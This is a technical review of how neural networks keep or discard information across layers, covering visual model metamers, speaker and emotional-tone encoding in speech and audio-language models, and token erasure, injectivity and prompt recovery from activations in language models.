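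Robustness itself does not seem to make metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. The version with smoothing had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at intermediate layers.

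*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore et al., 2025) compared metamers with images from a search that goes further from the original. The search looks for an image that differs as much as possible from the original, either in its pixels or at a chosen layer, while keeping the response of one output unit about the same. Other networks then classified the images into 12 categories. Each cell below gives the accuracy of standard networks, followed by that of adversarially trained ones.

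| Network that the images came from | Late-layer metamers | Images pushed away in pixels | Images pushed away at a late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.31, 0.12 | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.78, 0.64 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.84, 0.94 | 0.72, 0.89 |

Adversarial training almost solves the problem at this layer by the metamer test, at least when other networks classify the images. In the second test, its advantage is large for changes to pixels but much smaller for changes at a late layer, and a test with 25 people showed the same narrowing. The standard network's late-layer images are hard to recognise in the metamer column but fairly easy in the other. Part of the reason may be that Tausani and colleagues produced the second kind of image with a generator trained on naturalistic pictures, which keeps the search away from noise.

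Adversarial training can also make a network ignore too much. It teaches the network to keep its answer for every change below a certain size, but some changes of that size alter what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They then tested a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). Within that limit, they altered digits so that people would read them differently. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand, because the label it was guaranteed to keep was often no longer correct. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem with photographs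 once classifiers can withstand larger changes to them.

Another approach is to match each image to several networks at once, so that it cannot depend on an invariance that only one of them has. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, cycled through three or four networks while adjusting each image. Other networks recognised 42% of the resulting late-layer metamers on average, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks worked well, but groups of vision transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise the images. Unlike adversarial training, their method does not change the networks.

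More recent work suggests that these blind spots depend partly on a network's architecture. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 image networks from 15 architectural families to predict people's brain responses to photographs. They made 9,000 metamers, each of which had to preserve the predictions of every network in one family. A score of 0 means that the predicted responses did not change, and −1 means that they changed as much as they typically do between two different photographs. The average score was −0.087 within the family used to make the metamer and −0.413 in other families. Some of this gap is expected, because the search directly optimised the within-family score. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also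 found extreme invariance in networks that process graphs instead of images, and changes to architecture and training only partly reduced it.

Networks and people also differ at early layers. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph step by step, using people's answers to find the point at which they noticed a difference. People were less sensitive to changes in texture statistics from an early layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50 than to changes in those from a late one. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at the early layer. They tested appearance, while Feather and colleagues tested recognition. The mismatch is also in the opposite direction, because the early layer registers differences that people do not see.

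Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may not discard irrelevant properties the way these networks do. It could represent a word and its speaker along independent directions, so that a listener can recognise the word in any voice and still recognise the voice. They think training a network on several tasks at once might encourage this kind of representation, since a property irrelevant to one task may be needed for another.

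## Speaker identity in speech models

Several speech models represent a speaker's words and voice along nearly independent directions, much as Feather and colleagues suggest the brain may do. But the voice is hard to decode from some layers of these models, and language models that accept audio often answer as if they had received only a transcript.

### Why training favours the words

A transcription model should output the same text whoever is speaking. Information about the voice still helps the early layers identify sounds, because the same vowel has different frequencies in a child's speech and an adult's. Once the model has identified the sounds, its training doesn't reward preserving that information.

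Self-supervised speech models learn from recordings without transcripts, usually by predicting masked stretches of audio. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) describes the main variants. wav2vec 2.0 picks the correct speech unit for a masked moment from a set of candidates. HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds the moment belongs to, and WavLM does the same for recordings with added noise or a second voice. Training a model to predict such units should lead its last layers to represent the kind of sound rather than the speaker.

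*Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (Elbanna, 2023) offers this explanation for why probes of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a similar model, data2vec, recognised speakers best at an intermediate layer and less well after it. The explanation fits data2vec less closely, because that model predicts the continuous activations of another copy of itself instead of discrete units.

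Elbanna trained the probes on ordinary recordings and tested them on recordings played backwards to see what they relied on. Reversal preserves the frequencies of a voice but destroys the normal order of speech sounds. Accuracy dropped clearly in all three models, so the probes did not rely on voice quality alone. In the final layers, recordings of the same sentence clustered together regardless of speaker or emotion.

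This account explains why a model might drop the voice, but not why it represents the voice at all. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, studied a model called CPC, which learns to pick out the true continuation of a recording from a set of candidates. The wrong candidates all come from the same speaker as the recording, so recognising the voice does not help to rule them out. Yet a linear probe given a single frame (10 milliseconds of audio) identified which of 40 people was speaking with an error rate of 0.45%. Liu and colleagues do not establish why CPC encodes the speaker.

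### Eleven models, layer by layer

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models from four families on English recordings of 1,327 speakers. At each layer, they averaged the activations over a whole recording and trained a probe to identify the speaker. The probes had one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units, making them somewhat more powerful than linear probes. They were trained on 212,400 recordings, and 23,603 others were used to choose each model's best layer. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional layers that process the raw sound before the transformer layers.

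| Model | Transformer layers | Best layer for speaker identity | Accuracy at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0-Base | 12 | 3 | 84.3% |
| HuBERT-Base | 12 | 0 | 76.8% |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base | 12 | 0 | 81.3% |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 77.9% |
| WavLM-Base | 12 | 0 | 81.8% |
| WavLM-Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 83.6% |
| Wav2vec 2.0-Large | 24 | 19 | 96.0% |
| HuBERT-Large | 24 | 3 | 95.2% |
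| UniSpeech-SAT-Large | 24 | 4 | 96.5% |
| WavLM-Large | 24 | 3 | 98.7% |
| HuBERT-XLarge | 48 | 6 | 95.6% |

In ten of the eleven models, all but wav2vec 2.0-Large, the best layer for identifying speakers is in the first quarter of the network, as one would expect if later layers mainly encode words. But in several of the large models, accuracy falls at middle depth and rises again in the later layers. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the usual view that the final layers hold purely linguistic content does not fit these models.

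Pitch was easiest to read between layers 0 and 3 in every model, while speaking rate was easiest to read much later, and in HuBERT-XLarge at the last layer. The speaker's sex was easy to read throughout. Chiu and colleagues also probed networks trained to recognise speakers. Those probes identified the speaker about 98% of the time but classified speaking rate as high, normal or low with only 67% to 69% accuracy, compared with 85% to 88% at the best layers of the self-supervised models. Which attributes become hard to read evidently depends on what a network learned to do.

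The same speakers appear in the training and test recordings, so the study measures how well a probe distinguishes known voices. Many of the recordings come from audiobooks that volunteers read with their own equipment, so a probe may partly recognise the microphone or the room.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found a sharper fall and rise in the base version of wav2vec 2.0. They used linear probes on single frames from about 250 speakers. Speaker accuracy was 73% at layer 3, about 50% from layer 5 to layer 8, 81% at layer 10 and 95% at layer 12, the last. A separate probe identified phones, which are individual speech sounds such as the vowel in "cat". Its accuracy peaked at 74% to 76% from layer 5 to layer 10, then fell to 59% at layer 12. Among the transformer layers, speaker accuracy was lowest where phone accuracy was close to its peak.

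The middle layers must still carry speaker information despite their low speaker accuracy, because layer 12 could not recover a distinction they had erased. The information may be in the same frame in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or spread across other frames, from which attention later collects it.

However, the studies disagree about the same model. Chiu and colleagues place the peak of the base version at layer 3, while Shen and colleagues place it at layer 12. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda fitted linear probes to the same audiobook dataset as Shen and colleagues, but report that speaker accuracy declines in the deeper layers. Chiu and colleagues averaged over frames and trained their probe for only one pass through the data, which may account for part of the difference. Until someone varies these choices one at a time, the exact peak layer can't be attributed to the model alone.

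Shen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, predicting the activations from the speaker, the phones, the acoustics at each moment, and the grammar and meaning of the words. They left out one kind of feature at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. At every layer of the base model, leaving out the speaker worsened the prediction less than leaving out the phones or the acoustics. The speaker can therefore be very easy to identify from the activations while accounting for only a small part of how they vary. The comparison is rough, because a feature described by more numbers tends to explain more. When they trained the model to identify speakers, its last layers came to represent almost nothing but the speaker.

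### Late layers that do worse than an untrained network

Untrained networks are a useful comparison because random weights still pass on much of the input. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that probes identified speakers more accurately with depth in untrained networks. They suspect that the later layers average over more of the recording, which would smooth out the individual sounds and leave the voice. Probes identified speakers less accurately in the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec than in the untrained networks, so by this measure training had made the voice harder to identify.

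That seems to contradict the 95% that Shen and colleagues found at the last layer of wav2vec 2.0. The results probably differ because the two groups tested different versions of the model. Mohamed and colleagues call theirs "base-960h", and Shen and colleagues list wav2vec2-base-960h as a version further trained to transcribe speech. In a version trained this way, Shen and colleagues found that speaker accuracy declined with depth instead of recovering. The data2vec version in the 2024 study has the same suffix. If both models had learned to transcribe, the result is better evidence about transcription training than about self-supervised learning.

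Transcription training is probably not the whole explanation. In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) probed self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. Accuracy at identifying speakers was highest around layers 2 to 4, lower in layers 5 to 9, and in some cases high again at the last layer. But in layers 11 and 12 of the French model, it was lower than in an untrained network. Probes for phones also did badly at layer 11 of the French and English models, so the drop there is not specific to speaker information. Gubian and colleagues have no explanation for it.

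### Separate directions for speakers and phones

To learn how a layer can hold both the speaker and the phone, Liu and colleagues averaged CPC's activations over all of each speaker's frames, which gave one point per speaker, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these points varied most. They did the same for phones, then measured how closely the speaker and phone directions aligned, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). Across the top 20 speaker directions, alignment with the closest phone direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26, so the two subspaces are nearly orthogonal.

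This makes it possible to remove the speaker and leave the phone. If z is a frame's activation and v is a speaker direction of length 1, the operation is

z′ = z − (zᵀv)v,

which subtracts the part of z that lies along v. Liu and colleagues call it collapsing the direction. As a small example, let the first of two numbers represent the phone and the second the voice, so that v = (0, 1). Two people making the same sound might give (3, 2) and (3, −1). Collapsing v turns both into (3, 0), which erases the difference between the voices and leaves the phone untouched.

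Collapsing would remove some of the difference between phones if the directions were not orthogonal. For example, if v were (0.6, 0.8), two phones that differ by (1, 0) would differ by (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48) after the collapse, so the distance between them would shrink from 1 to 0.8.

In the larger of two CPC models, collapsing all 40 speaker directions raised the speaker probe's error from 0.45% to 82.3%, while the phone probe's error rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%. Random guessing among 40 people would be wrong 97.5% of the time, so a little speaker information remained. Sounds from different speakers also became easier to compare. The error fell from 4.1% to 3.8% in a test of whether a sound such as "aba" is closer to another "aba" than to an "apa".

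Liu and colleagues then collapsed the speaker directions found from 251 other people, and the error in recognising the original 40 speakers rose to 65.5%. The directions thus largely describe voices in general, though they miss some of what is particular to a new person. The separation is also incomplete because two of the main directions of variation distinguished male from female speakers but also reflected some differences between phones.

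Mohamed and colleagues extended the finding to five transformer models, including HuBERT and WavLM. They collapsed the speaker directions one by one, measured how much of the variation among phones remained, and combined the results into a single score. All the trained models scored high. Within each model, layers with better separation also tended to have more accurate phone probes. Separation was not significantly linked to speaker accuracy in any individual model, so good separation does not guarantee that the speaker is easy to identify.

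One explanation for the separation is that speakers and phones vary independently, since any speaker can make any sound in their language. Gubian and colleagues tested this idea with lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin. Certain tones occur more often with certain phones, and this dependence is weakest in Mandarin, stronger in Vietnamese and strongest in Thai. As the explanation predicts, the tone and phone directions were closest to orthogonal for Mandarin and furthest from it for Thai. With only three languages, the match could be a coincidence. The speaker and phone directions were orthogonal in all the models, including when the test language differed from the training language.

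Because of this arrangement, a model can recognise words in any voice without first removing information about the speaker. A later unit whose weights follow the phone directions responds the same way to two speakers saying the same phone, because the difference between the speakers lies in the null space of its weights. That difference remains in the layer the unit reads from.

### The voice inside a language model

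Most language models that accept audio use an encoder to process the sound and a projector to convert the result into the language model's format. If information about the speaker's voice is missing from the language model, the encoder may have removed it. Google's Gemma-4-12B has no encoder. It cuts the sound into 40-millisecond pieces and applies one linear projection to each, and the language model's 48 layers do the rest of the processing. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, fitted linear probes to all 48 layers, using 4,620 recordings of 462 people reading sentences aloud.

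| Attribute | Measure | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at layer 24 | Score at layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identity | Accuracy | 6 | 0.997 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Phone | Macro-F1 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Pitch | R² | 4 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Macro-F1 is a classification score averaged over the classes, and R² is the share of the variation that the probe predicts. Both equal 1 for a perfect probe. Guessing would identify the speaker with an accuracy of 0.002, so the probe, which made almost no errors at layer 6, was nearly useless at layer 24.

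The speaker's sex, as recorded in the dataset, remained readable until much later layers. The probe's macro-F1 for sex peaked at 0.998 in layer 8, stayed within 5% of that value until layer 33 and was still high at the last layer. This may be because recording sex as one of two values takes at most one bit, while specifying one of 462 speakers takes nearly nine. Pitch also differs between men and women on average, and some pitch information remained readable to the last layer, so the probe for sex may have relied on it.

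Information about phones faded along with information about speakers, so the late layers of Gemma do not simply drop the voice and keep the sounds of speech. They may represent whole words instead, but Rahul and colleagues did not probe for word identity. The R² for loudness also fell, from 0.94 at layer 5 to 0.03 at layer 48.

These layers could still encode information about the speaker in a form that linear probes miss. Rahul and colleagues gave the model only audio, because an instruction before the recording could alter the activations. A model asked to say who is talking might preserve more information about the voice. They also did not intervene on the activations, so the study does not show whether Gemma uses the speaker's identity or sex in its replies.

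### Whether the reply depends on how something was said

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared audio language models with a two-step system that transcribes the speech and passes only the text to a language model. The second step used the same language model as the audio model. Ultravox, an audio model built on Llama-3.1-8B, behaved almost identically to its two-step counterpart when classifying news stories by topic, with an agreement of 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In 81% of those cases the transcript was correct, so the mistakes arose in the language model rather than the audio processing.

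Similar answers could still come from different internal processes. Billa therefore looked for text inside Ultravox and a second model, Qwen2-Audio, and found words of the transcript emerging in the language model's layers. Ablating the directions that predict the text showed that the models need them to answer.

A transcript is enough for sorting news stories, but it leaves out tone of voice. Access to the sound gave three open audio models no advantage on a test of recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, where they scored between 30% and 44%, against 52% for a two-step system that used a different language model. Sound may have helped Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect sarcasm, where it scored 68% against the two-step system's 60%, although those two also use different language models.

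In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to a speaker's tone inside audio models, using recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They trained linear probes to recognise the style from three of the speakers and tested them on the fourth. They also asked each model to describe the speaker's tone and matched its words to the styles. Random guessing among the seven styles would be right 14% of the time.

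| Model | Probe at best encoder layer | Probe at last decoder layer | Model's own answers | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 79% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 74% | 54% | 0.27 |
| Chroma | 85% | 60% | 23% | 0.84 |

The decoder is the part that produces the answer. The leakage ratio describes whether the tone that a model names depends on the words or on the delivery. If t is the named tone, x the sentence and e the speaking style, the ratio is

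NMI(t, x) / (NMI(t, x) + NMI(t, e)),

where NMI is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For Qwen2-Audio this is 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056), or about 0.98, which means that its answers depended almost entirely on the words. For the sentence "Go to hell!", it named the tone as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles.

Qwen2-Audio retained information about speaking style but hardly used it. Probes could read the style with 78% to 80% accuracy at every layer of its decoder, yet the model recognised only 1% of whispered recordings as whispering, compared with 94% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Chroma lost some of the style information. Its probe accuracy fell to about 58% where the sound representation entered the next part of the model, recovered to 80% and then dropped again.

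The gap between the probes and the answers somewhat overstates the problem. The probes were trained on examples of the seven labels, while the models had to describe the speech in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni tended to describe sad speech as sleepy, which was marked wrong even though the model had evidently responded to the slow, quiet delivery. The leakage ratio is also biased, because there are many more sentences than styles. When Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences into seven groups, the ratios fell to 0.79 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.32 for Chroma and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The order stayed the same, but Chroma no longer looks driven mainly by the words.

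Testing whether a model's answer changes when only the delivery changes avoids both difficulties. Qwen2-Audio named the same tone in all seven styles for 31% of the sentences, and Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 0.6%. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, which would encourage it to preserve tone. This is plausible, but the two models also have different projectors and decoders. Chroma also learned to produce speech, in cloned voices, yet its answers were nearly as poor as Qwen2-Audio's.

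Koduru and colleagues tried to repair Qwen2-Audio by retraining its projector to make the style easier to read and the words harder, but the leakage ratio stayed at 0.98. They infer that style and content share dimensions that no linear projector can separate. But the style was already easy to read throughout the decoder, which they left unchanged, so a simpler possibility is that the decoder still didn't use the style information it received.

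## Token identity in language models: lost to probes, recoverable by search

The tokens a language model receives often have little to do with meaning. Llama-2-7b, a model with 32 layers, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The model has to combine these pieces into a word, and after that it may no longer need their identities. Within the early layers, linear probes become unable to identify the pieces. But a mathematical proof implies that the activations almost certainly still contain enough information to distinguish them, and a search algorithm can recover a whole prompt from the activations.

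### Where probes lose the tokens

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe took the activations at one layer and one token position, and predicted either the token at that position, one of the three before it or the one after it. The possible answers were the model's entire vocabulary, about 32,000 tokens for Llama-2 and 128,000 for Llama-3. The researchers then tested the probes on factual prompts about named subjects, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", using only prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b).

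At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues place the loss at around layer 10. The drop was milder at the first and middle tokens of names, and tokens outside names did not show the pattern. Single-token names did not show it either, and the probes recovered the token before them with nearly 100% accuracy. The drop therefore seems to depend on having several tokens to combine, not just on reaching the end of a name. The same drop appeared at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

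In general text, the current and previous tokens also gradually become harder to read in later layers, while the next token becomes easier to predict. At the ends of words and names, the loss occurs earlier.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has an implicit vocabulary of words, names and idioms, and that it overwrites "Star" and "Wars" with a representation of the film series, an effect they call erasure. But they trained the probes on all kinds of token together, so the last token of a name might still encode the earlier ones along directions that other kinds of token rarely use. They checked that the names were no rarer in the probes' training data than other sequences, so unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain why the probes fail.

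### The erasure score

To find the items in this vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues gave every sequence of tokens a score based on the probes. Let δ be the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token at layer 1, minus the probability at layer 9. A positive δ means that the token became harder to read. For a two-token word w1 w2 that follows the tokens u1 u2, the score uses five of these drops:

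ψ = [δ(w2 from w2) + δ(w1 from w2) − δ(u2 from w2) − δ(u2 from w1) − δ(u1 from w1)] / 5.

Here "w1 from w2" means reading the token w1 from the activations at the position of w2. Losing tokens inside the word raises the score, and losing tokens before the word lowers it. For a sequence of n tokens, the score is the average of 1 + 2n terms.

If the first two probabilities fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and the other three did not change, the score would be (0.8 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.32. The word "storm", which Llama-2-7b splits into two tokens, scored 0.716, so its five terms add up to 5 × 0.716 = 3.58. The first two can contribute at most 1 each, so at least 1.58 must come from the other three. This means the tokens before "storm" became much easier to read between layers 1 and 9. A high score can thus reflect a gain of information about the context as well as a loss of information about the word's own tokens.

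The score is only moderately good at listing a model's vocabulary. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But these included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists", perhaps because that model's larger token vocabulary already includes more whole words.

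### How the pieces become a word

Probes alone can't show that the model builds a word from its pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that word representations emerge at a word's last token, and a later patching study traced how this happens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that have their own token in Llama-2-7B and compared the model's activations for the split and intact versions. At the second-to-last layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or", so the model reconstructed "poor" well, but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

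These two words end in the same token, so any difference at that position must come from the first token, through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output from successful runs into failed ones. For pairs like this one, the patch closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a full reconstruction of the other run's word. For pairs that share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the same patch closed 1% of the gap. Patching the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention evidently brings in a signal about the earlier token, and the feed-forward part combines it with the current one. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models they tested, though some models spread them over as many as ten layers.

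The choice of tokens can still affect the output. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word. The model's most likely next token matched that of the intact word for 78% of the best-reconstructed fifth of splits and 24% of the worst fifth. Even the successful splits in the pairs had an average similarity of about 0.95, so their activations still differed from those of the intact words.

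### Why different prompts get different activations

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that a decoder-only transformer, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, is almost surely injective. For two different prompts s and s′, with final-layer activations r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ) at their last tokens and weights θ after training,

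s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

with probability 1 over the random initial weights. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

First, they show that the activations are real-analytic functions of the weights, which means that near any setting of the weights, a convergent power series gives the activations exactly. Polynomials, exponentials and smooth activation functions such as GELU are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions, and quotients with nonzero denominators. A transformer built from these operations is therefore real-analytic.

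The second part concerns collisions, which are cases where two prompts produce identical activations. In the earlier example, a unit added r1 and r2, which lost the sign of the input because both weights were 1. Let the weights be w1 and w2 instead. The inputs +2 and −2 now give 2w1 and 2w2, and the squared distance between the results is

h(w1, w2) = (2w1 − 2w2)² = 4(w1 − w2)².

This is zero only if w1 = w2. These points form a line in the (w1, w2) plane, and a line has no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing on it. Similarly, in any number of dimensions, a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume (measure zero).

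One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that the distance is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ at the last position, the network can pass on that position's embedding, the vector that initially represents the token. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets also has measure zero.

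Third, training must not push the weights onto such a set. Suppose the loss in the two-weight example is (w1 − w2)²/2. A gradient step of size η multiplies the difference w1 − w2 by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, each step shrinks the difference to 0.8 of its previous value, so it never reaches zero, but with η = 0.5 a single step makes the weights equal, wherever they started. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a transformer's usual loss can't compress a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume, although it can stretch or bend the region.

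*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the last token's activations at every layer, as long as some setting of the weights separates all prompts at that layer. It also covers other smooth training methods, such as the widely used optimiser Adam.

### Collision tests and exceptions

Real computers store weights with limited precision, so the possible settings form a finite grid and the proof does not strictly apply. Direct tests are therefore useful. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts' activations was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Most random pairs of texts have little in common, so the researchers also ran a harder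 test, adding every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations. They still found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B across 343 billion pairs per model.

Von Strauss found that the activations also grow with depth, and that the distances stay roughly the same relative to the activations' average size. The growing distances therefore do not mean that later layers separate prompts better.

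A model can be designed to have collisions, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that swapping them changes nothing. The proof also doesn't cover ReLU, which is not real-analytic. For any positive w, max(0, wx) is zero at both x = −2 and x = −5, so the weights that cause this collision fill half of the number line instead of a set with no volume. Transformers with ReLU may still avoid collisions, since their other units and skip connections may keep the inputs apart.

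Quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of levels to save memory, can also cause collisions. Rounding can't make two activations equal if it changes each by less than half the distance between them, but a larger change might. For example, 2 and 1.998 stay distinct if each changes by less than 0.001, but rounding to the nearest hundredth turns both into 2.00. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits and found no collisions. At 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. The largest activation in each layer set the spacing of the levels, so a few extreme values may have made the rounding unnecessarily coarse. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits instead. Rounding the weights changes the function the network computes, but it doesn't force nearby activations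 onto the same value.

### Recovering a prompt by search

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the activations at every token position in one layer. Later tokens do not affect earlier positions, so SIPIT can work from left to right. At each position it tries a token, runs the model on the text recovered so far plus that token, and checks whether the result matches the recorded activations.

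Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, the prompt is "a b", and each position has a single activation. With invented numbers, the search looks like this:

| Position | Recorded activation | Result for a | Result for b | Result for c | Recovered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.90 | a |
| Second, after a | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.44 | b |

For a prompt of 2 tokens from a vocabulary of 3, SIPIT needs at most 3 tries per position, or 6 in total. For a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the maximum is 640,000 tries, although about 10⁹⁰ such prompts exist. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose promising tokens first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds, compared with about 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. On versions of Mistral-7B and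 Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it made no errors and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) shows that a search can fail even when the information is there. Słowikowski and Majewski inverted the last layer of GPT-2 Small by adjusting an artificial embedding until it reproduced the recorded activations, and only then looking for a real token among its nearest neighbours. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates. On a common set of 100 prompts, the two settings recovered 73% and 96%. SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and recovered all 100, so the information was present even for the prompts that the other method missed.

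Common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma caused many of the errors. Their embeddings lie close together, so a slightly inaccurate result can match the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski could also tell, without seeing the original text, whether a recovery had succeeded, because a wrong token left a much larger mismatch with the recorded activations.

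These results matter for privacy because some systems run part of a model on a user's device and send only the activations to a server. Both groups argue that such activations should get the same protection as the text.

### Why the probes fail where the search succeeds

A decoder-only model computes the activations at "Wars" without using any later tokens, so they are the same as if the prompt had ended there. Injectivity therefore applies to the positions where Feucht and colleagues found erasure. If the "Star" before "Wars" were a different token, the activations at "Wars" would almost surely differ. "Erasure" is too strong a word because the tokens are, in the terms used earlier for small networks, present but not linearly readable.

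The probe and SIPIT also have very different tasks. A probe has to recover "Star" from the activations at "Wars" alone, using one fixed set of weights for every context. SIPIT recovers "Star" from the activations at "Star" itself, so when it reaches "Wars", it has already recovered every earlier token and has only "Wars" left to identify. It can also use the whole model to calculate what each candidate token would produce, so it doesn't need a rule for reading tokens directly from activations.

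Recovering a prompt from its last position alone is much harder. The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for finding it to future work. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text, presents a similar problem. In practice, different texts have different codes, and anyone can check a guess by computing its code, but there is no simple way to work out the text from its code. The search is easier with a transformer than with a hash because gradients can guide the guesses.

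### What injectivity implies for use and monitoring

The theorem also holds for an untrained transformer with random weights. That network has not learned to do anything with words, yet its activations are different for every prompt. Injectivity therefore doesn't imply that a later layer uses a distinction. The distinction may go unused, like the sign that the skip connection carried in the earlier example.

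Interventions can show when a model uses the exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that copy individual tokens from earlier text and others that copy whole words or concepts. Ablating the token-copying heads made the models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Models therefore use the exact tokens for verbatim copying and rely on the concept heads for tasks such as translating words. However, the token-copying heads could read each token at its own position, so the experiment does not settle whether any later layer uses the trace of "Star" that remains at "Wars".

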